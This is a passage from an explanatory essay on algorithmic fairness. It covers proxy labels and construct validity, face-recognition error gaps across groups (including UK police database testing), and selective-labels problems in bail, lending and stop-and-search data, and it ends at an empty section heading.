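The choice of label moderately affected how much cost or illness each model identified, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer could have justified any of the three labels on predictive accuracy alone.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

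The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the features and the training method the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

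The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, since a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients with a given illness were less likely to receive a diagnosis, the count would understate the true gap. The blood test results are less prone to this problem, although they too exist only for patients who saw a doctor.

### The parts of construct validity

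Psychologists and political scientists have had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or ideology, and have developed ways to check whether a measure captures its concept. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these checks to classifiers and other computer systems. They argue that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a concept and its measure.

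A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also describe the UK's Universal Credit system, which measured income over a rolling month. Someone paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The designers could have found this fault by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the date the month began.

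A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts:

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | High earners usually have a higher social status than low earners, so income seems a reasonable measure of status. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Care costs depend on access to care as well as on health. |
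| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | A teacher received a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it should not? | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs differed in health. |
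| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the concept? | People of low status tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families often have low incomes and good health. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers judged by test scores have a reason to teach to the test. |

Classifiers are usually tested on examples held back from training, but this test detects none of these problems because the held-back examples carry the same proxy label. For example, a model can predict the costs of new patients extremely well and still misjudge their health.

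Some of the checks are weak on their own. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that a measure without face validity is not valid, but that having face validity proves very little. Convergent validity can also mislead. COMPAS, a US score that predicts reoffending, would probably correlate with other scores that use arrests in place of crimes, because they share the same fault.

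Discriminant validity is hard to judge when groups really do differ. Jacobs and Wallach fault the care-management score on this ground because only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Yet Black patients made up about 12 percent of the data, so the 18 percent figure alone could suggest the score favoured them. The figure is too low only because Black patients were much sicker, and the researchers needed a separate measure of illness to show that.

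Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and their list of its seven parts sets no minimum standard. The list is most useful before training, when designers can still choose another label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same list to examine language models that grade text.

### Recorded strokes and recorded arrests

A diagnosis can be a flawed label for illness, just as cost can, though the flaw is harder to see because a diagnosis seems much closer to the target concept. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so models can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

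A stroke, for example, appears in a hospital's records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises the stroke, so a label taken from those records reflects care-seeking as well as illness. Suppose 2 percent of people in each of two groups will have a stroke, but the hospital records 90 percent of the strokes in one group and 60 percent in the other. A model that predicts the records perfectly will give the groups average scores of 1.8 and 1.2 percent. If the hospital offers preventive care to people who score above 1.5 percent, more of it will go to the group that already sees doctors more often. Past visits for unrelated complaints could also raise a patient's score, because people who often see a doctor are more likely to have a stroke recorded.

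Arrests pose a harder problem, because no test can reveal an undetected crime. Police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, which officers often find by looking for them. Some researchers therefore evaluate risk scores only on arrests for violence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for doing so: the racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe, police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest, and several earlier studies found that police arrested Black offenders at lower rates than white ones.

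Fogliato and colleagues then tested this case on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery. This difference arose largely because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may devote fewer resources to less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

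For assault and robbery, arrests may understate offending by Black people more than by white people, the reverse of the usual concern about drug arrests. The evidence covers only crimes that reached the police, and the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes the researchers included. Differences between places and types of offence were large, so a score trained on arrests could, for example, severely underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders.

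Adding features can make this worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel found in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. A small example shows how. Suppose police arrest 80 percent of reoffenders in heavily policed areas and 40 percent in lightly policed ones, and that equal numbers of people fall into each row of this table:

| Person | Chance of reoffending | Chance of arrest |
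|---|---|---|
| Past convictions, heavily policed area | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Past convictions, lightly policed area | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No convictions, heavily policed area | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| No convictions, lightly policed area | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A court wants to supervise the half of these people with the highest scores. If the model uses only past convictions, it selects everyone who has them. Of those selected, 50 percent will reoffend and 30 percent will be arrested. If the model also uses the area, it selects everyone from heavily policed areas. The model then looks better when judged by arrests, because 32 percent of those selected will be arrested, but only 40 percent will reoffend.

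### A label that joins fraud with honest mistakes

A single label can also cover several different things. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which is difficult to establish. Coston (2026) reports in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the department instead labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. Investigations later found that the model made more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability.

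The label alone could produce such differences. Suppose claimants with simple circumstances have a 2 percent chance of committing fraud and a 3 percent chance of making an honest mistake, while claimants whose health and income often change have a 1 percent chance of fraud and a 12 percent chance of a mistake. A model trained on all inaccuracies would give the first group a score of 5 percent and the second 13 percent. Investigators who used these scores to look for fraud would start with the second group, even though its members are half as likely to have committed it.

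If the department only wants to correct payments, the target concept is an inaccurate claim, so the same label is suitable. The department already runs Targeted Case Reviews to check whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit. According to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim identified as at risk may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud.

The department's use of such models was still changing in late 2026. An MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply of 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". On 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP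 Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that selects claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the distinction protects claimants only if reviewers do not treat a claim as suspected fraud because it was selected. Reviews also produce outcomes only for the claims that somebody chose to check.

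### Testing whether a model predicts something forbidden

Coston proposes a statistical test for one part of construct validity, discriminant validity. It asks whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than an outcome it should not be predicting, such as race. The designers do not need to observe the target concept, but they need at least one outcome that reflects it better than the forbidden outcome does. With several permitted outcomes, the test works as follows:

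1. Choose the permitted outcomes and the forbidden one. A law school might permit first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and forbid race.
2. Set some people aside and use their data to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome, so that it becomes a probability of good first-year grades, a probability of passing the bar, and so on.
3. For each remaining person, calculate the loss for every outcome and rank the outcomes from best predicted (1) to worst predicted (4).
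4. Average the forbidden outcome's rank over all these people. If the four losses were interchangeable, the average would be about 2.5.
5. Shuffle each person's losses among the four outcomes many times, and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. If this is rare enough, the score passes.

A score that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted ones is unlikely to pass the test. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a real difference. Designers who test several models or several forbidden outcomes need a stricter standard for each test, because every additional test is another chance to pass by luck.

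Coston applied the test to data on US law students. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. Gender was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7 percent of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4 percent, so the model passed for gender. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent, so the model failed for race. A second model, trained to keep an adversary from predicting race, also failed.

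The result for race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. Coston recalibrates the scores to prevent such imbalances from deciding the result, but this does not fully work. After recalibration, a score that contains no information about race gives everyone a 93 percent chance of being white. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is then 0.07 for each white person. For an outcome that splits people evenly, such as above-median grades, an uninformative score has a loss of 0.69. Race would rank ahead of both grade outcomes for 93 percent of people, so its average rank would be at most about 2.1, and the score would fail.

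Other figures support Coston's conclusion about the simple model. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and only 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. The case against the second model is much weaker, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with the permitted outcomes (0.14 to 0.21).

COMPAS also failed when Coston tested it with a new arrest as the permitted outcome. It failed clearly when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, and narrowly when the forbidden outcome was being Black (p = 0.0255, where passing required 0.025 or less). The imbalance problem may affect the age result too, since fewer than a third of defendants were under 25 even in the highest-scoring quarter. The AUC was 0.70 for a new arrest and 0.69 for being under 25, so the scores separated younger from older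 defendants almost as well as they separated those arrested again from those who were not.

Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS was valid. As Coston notes, a score can predict arrests better than it predicts race or age even if arrests are a poor proxy for crime. The test can detect a score that mostly tracks a forbidden outcome, but it doesn't measure whether the permitted outcomes are good proxies.

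### When a proxy is good enough

Designers often have to use a proxy because nobody can directly observe social status, need for care or the risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height requires decisions about shoes, hair and wheelchairs. Cost was a reasonable proxy in some respects. It correlates strongly with health, insurers record it carefully, and reducing costs was one of the programme's aims. Insurers also need to predict cost itself when planning next year's budget, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

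This defence justifies using some proxy, but not every proxy. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a condition for a proxy to be unbiased. If the proxy results from the true outcome, as cost results from illness, it is unbiased when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each proxy value, whatever their group. If the proxy comes before the true outcome, as high blood pressure comes before heart disease, it is unbiased when people with the same proxy value have the same chance of the true outcome, whatever their group.

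A proxy can meet this condition and still be very inaccurate. If, in every group, 20 percent of the patients with high needs had low costs and 20 percent of the others had high costs, a model trained on costs would still rank patients in the right order. Actual care costs fail the condition, since care for Black patients costs $1,801 less than care for white patients with the same number of health conditions.

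Making a model better at predicting a biased proxy can make it more unfair. For example, people often fit a separate model for each group to make predictions equally reliable. If the label is cost, the separate models would learn more precisely how much less the health system spends on Black patients, and would give them lower scores at the same level of illness. An evaluation based on cost would show an improvement.

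The condition is hard to check directly because doing so requires the quantity that nobody recorded. A second proxy can help if there is good reason to think it unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if groups with equal scores differ on an unbiased proxy that results from the target, they must also differ on the target. Groups that match on the proxy may still differ on the target, because noise in the proxy can hide a real difference. Blood tests could therefore reveal the bias in the care-management score, but similar results for both groups would not have proved the score fair.

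Even a perfect measure of need may not identify the people a programme can help. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should consider how a prediction changes decisions and outcomes, as well as how accurate it is. Wisconsin used a model to warn schools about pupils likely to drop out, but an observational study found that the warnings had little or no effect on how well pupils did. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

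## Groups that are scarce in the training data

A classifier can perform poorly on a group that supplies few of the training examples, even if every label is correct and records what the designers intended. Sometimes the model must apply a single rule to everyone, and the majority's examples determine that rule. In other cases the model could learn a separate rule for each group, but it has too few examples of the smaller group to do so. Collecting more data helps in the second case but may not help in the first.

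### When one rule has to serve everyone

Suppose a clinic wants to detect a disease from a blood measurement that runs from 0 to 100. It has data on 900 past patients from group A and 100 from group B, with measurements spread evenly over the range in both groups. Everyone above 60 in group A has the disease, as does everyone above 40 in group B. The classifier is not given a patient's group, so it must use one threshold, t, for all patients.

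A threshold between 40 and 60 wrongly flags the patients in group A who fall between t and 60, and misses the patients in group B who fall between 40 and t. The number of errors is

9 × (60 − t) + (t − 40) = 500 − 8t

This keeps falling until t reaches 60, the correct threshold for group A. The rule then makes 20 errors and is 98 percent accurate. All 20 errors are in group B, where the rule misses a third of the 60 patients who have the disease.

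Each step the threshold moves below 60 adds nine errors in group A for each one it prevents in group B. A compromise in proportion to the size of the groups would put the threshold at 58 and make 18 errors in each group, or 36 in total. Real diseases rarely begin at an exact value, so in practice the best shared threshold tends to be somewhat below the majority's.

With 90,000 patients from group A and 10,000 from group B, training would produce the same threshold. Balancing the data does not remove the errors either. If each group supplied 500 patients, every threshold between 40 and 60 would produce 100 errors, and the clinic could only choose how to divide them between the groups. To make fewer errors, the classifier needs a feature that indicates which threshold applies, such as group membership.

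### When the smaller group has too few examples

Now suppose the benefit office lets its classifier use group membership. Its records contain 100 applications from people with fluctuating incomes, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. The true chance of a serious error for these applicants is 0.4 in both groups, so with a threshold of 1/2 the office should flag neither group.

After training, each group's score equals the share of errors in its examples. By chance, that share will exceed one half in about 2 percent of samples of 90 (group A), but in about 17 percent of samples of 10 (group B). The usual size of the sampling error is √(p × (1 − p)/n), where p is the true chance of an error and n is the number of examples. This gives 0.05 for group A and 0.15 for group B.

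Such errors can go in either direction, so the smaller group may get lenient treatment as easily as harsh. They depend on the number of examples from the group, whereas the clinic's threshold depended on each group's share of the examples. With 90 applications from group B, the office could score that group as reliably as it now scores group A, even if group A supplied nine million.

Large models fall between these two cases. A neural network can often infer the group from other features and fit a separate rule for it, but most training methods favour simple rules, which pulls the rule for a small group towards the majority's. The harm this does varies. Ceccon and colleagues altered the labels in seven datasets and also varied the number of examples from the disadvantaged group. They concluded that scarcity causes less discrimination than people often assume, and that wrong labels combined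 with proxy features can matter far more.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence on scarce groups comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. *Gender Shades* first examined two public benchmarks, in which 79.6 percent and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the first, a US government benchmark called IJB-A, so misclassifying a third of them would add just 1.5 percentage points to a program's overall error rate on that benchmark.

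Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the final skin labels on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types and the three darkest. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of this set. The three products had these error rates:

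| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Neither skin type nor sex alone accounts for this pattern. Face++ was slightly more accurate for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

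Almost all the darker-skinned politicians were African and almost all the lighter-skinned ones were European, so differences in the countries' photographs could have contributed to the gap in error rates. When the researchers checked this by analyzing South African politicians separately, darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse. Their products misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively, although their overall error rates were 8.7 and 6.6 percent.

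The speed of the improvement shows that the gaps were not inherent to the task. Scarce training data may or may not have caused them, because Microsoft said at the time that it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, and nobody outside the company could separate the two effects.

### The search of the UK police database

Police use a different kind of program to identify a suspect from a photograph. It compares the photograph with a database of known faces, gives each comparison a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring faces above a threshold. The category here is "the same person". UK forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, against about 19 million images of people in custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

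In December 2025 the government published a test of the algorithm behind these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, roughly 30,000 of men and 30,000 of women from each of three ethnic groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any face returned above the threshold was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one such face.

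The table gives this rate at five thresholds. Its last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
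| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Right person found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Like the clinic, the algorithm applies one threshold to groups that need different ones. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for white subjects produced almost no false matches, but one in ten searches for Black women produced one. At 0.9, there were no false matches, but the algorithm found only 87 percent of the Black subjects who were in the database, compared with 91 percent of the white subjects.

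The gap at 0.8 is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 suggests that the false-match rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for white subjects. But the rate for white subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as happens when one person accounts for all of a group's errors. One more such person would roughly halve the ratio. At 0.7, the ratio is between four and five, although the difference in percentage points is far larger than at 0.8.

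The balanced database also differs from the real one. If the police images followed the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites for 2020 to 2022, they would include about 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men. A larger pool is more likely to contain a lookalike, and false matches usually come from the same group as the person in the photograph. The false positive rate could therefore rise much more for white men than for Black women in real searches. The people at risk from a false match are those in the database, because police might treat them as suspects.

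The Home Office has not said which threshold police use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. On the laboratory's clear photographs, even a threshold of 0.9 kept 92 percent of the correct matches. Either most of the lost matches were wrong, or police photographs score much lower than the laboratory's.

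One clue to the setting is the Home Office's statement that, at the operational setting, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

### The replacement algorithm

The government has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia to replace Cognitec's. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), testers gave Idemia's algorithm the same photographs. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale, it found everyone in the database and returned no false matches, so there was no gap between groups.

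Error rates differed between groups outside that range. At a low threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed 7.5 percent of Black subjects and 2.6 percent of Asian subjects. Blurred images from security cameras may also make right and wrong matches hard to separate, in which case no threshold would avoid both kinds of error.

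Still, the improvement from Cognitec's algorithm to Idemia's is large. When Cognitec's overall false positive rate was 2.7 percent, its rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. When Idemia's overall rate was 2 percent, its rates were 1.5 percent for white subjects and 2.4 percent for Black subjects. Since the volunteers and photographs were the same, most of Cognitec's gap must come from its algorithm and not from anything that makes the faces impossible to tell apart.

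The replacement has been slow. The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026) that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026. In November 2026, it announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could adopt the new algorithm "from next year", and called the algorithm "without bias". That is true of the recommended range on the laboratory's photographs, but not of every setting. Police inspectors still found bias in the algorithm in use that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

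### Did the training sample cause the gaps?

Scarcity is a plausible explanation for false matches. Developers train a face recognition network to give photographs of the same person similar representations and photographs of different people dissimilar ones. If the training set contains few people from some group, the network may never learn the features that distinguish them from one another. If so, it gives different members of the group similar representations and, at a threshold that suits the majority, matches them as the same person.

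Some evidence suggests that face recognition algorithms are less accurate for groups that are scarce in their training data. In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues trained an algorithm on the faces of one ethnic or age group at a time and found that this improved its accuracy for that group. In the US government's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka found that many algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but that a number of algorithms developed in China did not. The Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, although the testers could not see the training data.

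But Klare and colleagues also tested two algorithms that involve no training, so a skewed training sample cannot explain any gaps in their accuracy. These algorithms were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30, the same groups for which the commercial products did worse.

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained networks on seven mixtures of male and female faces, using two datasets and three loss functions, for 42 training runs in all. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women were still less accurate for women, yet the gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women. The mixture with the smallest gap did not produce the highest accuracy for women, for men or overall.

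In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared networks trained on different racial mixtures of faces. Networks trained only on African faces had smaller differences in accuracy between racial groups than networks trained on a balanced set. Mixtures with extra African faces also reduced the differences. Adding more photographs of people already in the dataset, instead of photographs of new people, could improve accuracy for every group. A dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can therefore still be unbalanced in its number of photographs per person, which can affect accuracy.

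A simple model accounts for part of this. Suppose a group's error rate is c/√n, where n is its number of training examples and c measures how hard its members are to tell apart in the available photographs. If c is twice as large for one group as for another, that group has twice the error rate when both have the same number of examples, and it needs four times as many examples to match the other's error rate. The model fits the result for African faces but not the result for women, for whom extra examples should have narrowed the gap.

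Later work points to causes outside the sample. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023), Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues noted that beards make men's faces vary more, and that hairstyles cover men's and women's faces to different extents. When they selected test photographs in which hair covered the face equally, most of the gap in accuracy between men and women disappeared. Hair might explain part of the difference between Black women and Black men in the police test, but probably not all of it, because Asian men had a slightly higher false positive rate than Asian women.

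Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, kept the training data fixed and searched for better network designs and training settings. They found designs that were more accurate than the standard ones and performed more equally across groups. Two companies could therefore train on identical photographs and sell products with very different gaps in accuracy between groups. The data still matters, since a design that works well on a skewed sample may owe its advantage to that skew.

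### What an audit cannot show without the training data

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) lists training data among the possible sources of bias in police systems, along with the design of the technology and the choice of people on a watchlist. An auditor who has only the finished product can measure a gap, find the thresholds at which it appears, and compare products on the same photographs. The laboratory did all of this for Cognitec and Idemia, but no one can tell from its results whether the gap came from a training set with few Black women, a poor network design, or training photographs that exposed darker skin badly.

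The software's age also matters. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A newer version might have a smaller gap because of better data, a better design or both.

Knowing how many people from each group appear in the training set would not establish why error rates differ between groups. The experiments with balanced datasets show that error rates can differ even when the counts are equal, so a skewed count does not prove that the skew caused the difference. To find out whether it did, the developer would have to retrain the same network with a different mixture of faces, keep everything else the same, and test both versions on the same photographs. An outside auditor cannot do that for a commercial product without the training images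 and the training code.

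## Outcomes known only for people already singled out

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying a weapon only if they search the pedestrian. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named such outcomes "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if a judge released the defendant.

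Selective labels are a different problem from a shortage of data, though the two are easy to confuse. Loan officers approve the applicants they judge likely to repay, so the applicants they refuse differ from the ones they approve. More examples make the scores for a small group more reliable, but more loans approved by the same officers do not help in the same way.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as a confusion of two probabilities. X is a person's recorded features, Y is the outcome, and D = 1 is a decision that reveals the outcome. The designers want P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome among everyone with those features, but training gives them P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among people with those features whom somebody had already picked out.

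Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by weighting it, so that a person who had a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample counts as ten people. This works only if everyone had some chance of entering and that chance depended only on recorded features. Selective labels often violate both conditions. New Hampshire may refuse bail to people arrested for murder, and no weighting can recover how they would have behaved if released. Judges may also respond to a defendant's behavior in court, which the database may not record.

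De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for the problem in records from Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome (whether the child was living away from home within two years) is known only for those. The researchers trained one model on the investigated cases and another to predict the workers' decisions. For calls that workers would almost certainly dismiss, the first model also predicted a fairly low risk, so there was little sign of the problem. The researchers then altered the data so that workers investigated only the calls they had been most likely to investigate and correctly dismissed all the others. The model trained on investigated cases now predicted a high risk for many of the dismissed calls, an error that a test on investigated cases alone did not reveal.

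### Testing a model when outcomes are missing

Missing outcomes also limit what a test can establish. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model rejected applicants whom loan officers had approved, the company could check the decision against their repayment records. It had no such records for applicants whom the model approved but the officers had rejected, because they never received loans.

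For example, suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a model would have approved 650, including 550 of the officers' 600. If 55 of those 550 defaulted, the model's default rate could be from 8 percent (if the 100 whom only the model would have approved would all have repaid) to 24 percent (if none would have). A larger sample with the same proportions would not narrow this range. D'Amour describes a newer method that does narrow it, by combining the results of two groups of officers in a randomised trial, but some uncertainty remains.

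Lakkaraju and colleagues address part of the problem with a method they call contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Say one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge, who hears similar cases, releases 70. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 to whom the model gives the highest risk scores, and count how many of the other 70 failed to return to court. If fewer failed to return than among the strict judge's 70, the model's selections are better than the strict judge's at that release rate. The method cannot assess the model on the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

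### When a model inherits past prejudice and when it reverses it

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on the records of prejudiced people may or may not be prejudiced in the same direction, depending on what its designers use as the label.

Suppose police have stopped 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians, all with the same recorded age, location and time of day. In each group, 50 are calm and each have a 4 percent chance of carrying contraband, 30 are nervous and each have a 20 percent chance, and 20 are evasive and each have a 50 percent chance. Officers see this behavior but do not record it. On average, 18 people in each group are carrying contraband.

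The officers search white pedestrians only if the chance is at least 40 percent, but they are prejudiced against Black pedestrians and search them if it is at least 10 percent. In Rambachan and Roth's notation, they search a Black pedestrian when the chance is at least c − τ, where c is the cost of a search (here 0.4) and τ is the extra value they place on searching a Black person (here 0.3). The last column shows what would happen if they were so prejudiced that they searched every Black pedestrian.

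| | White | Black | Black, if officers search everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searched | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Searches that find contraband | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Score if the label is what the search found, using searched people only | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Score if the label is the decision to search | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Score if the label is a successful search, counting unsearched people as carrying nothing | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

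A model trained on what the searches found gives Black pedestrians the lower score, and the score falls further as the officers become more prejudiced. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It happens because officers search only the most suspicious white pedestrians but search many Black pedestrians who gave little cause for suspicion. With either of the other two labels, the model inherits the prejudice. The third label does this because it fills in missing data by recording every unsearched person as innocent, and the officers' prejudice affects whom they search.

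The same reasoning applies when prejudice is the reason a group has fewer labels. A manager who hires white applicants with a 50 percent chance of doing well, but requires an 80 percent chance from Black applicants, will hire few Black people, and those few will tend to do better than white colleagues with similar CVs. A model trained on the job performance of the people hired will favour Black applicants, but one trained on the manager's hiring decisions will reject them, like the model trained on the records of an employer who turned down graduates of women's colleges.

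The scores are still wrong after the reversal. In the example, the true chance is 0.18 for both groups, so the model overestimates it more for white pedestrians than for Black pedestrians. In hiring, greater prejudice moves the score for Black applicants further from the truth, even though the change in score helps them.

The result also assumes that decision-makers know something relevant that the data leave out, and that they apply a different threshold to one group. It assumes that outcomes are recorded honestly. This assumption is false if officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore what they find on white ones. Finally, the model's inputs must include people's race or other features that predict it. Otherwise, prejudice against one group can change the scores of the other.

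Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the data. To simulate prejudice, they deleted the results of searches below a risk cut-off, which they set lower for Black people. As they increased the simulated prejudice, a model trained on what searches found placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels placed more there. The effect can therefore appear in realistic data, but the simulation doesn't show how New York's officers chose whom to search, because the researchers added the prejudice themselves.

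### Amsterdam's Smart Check

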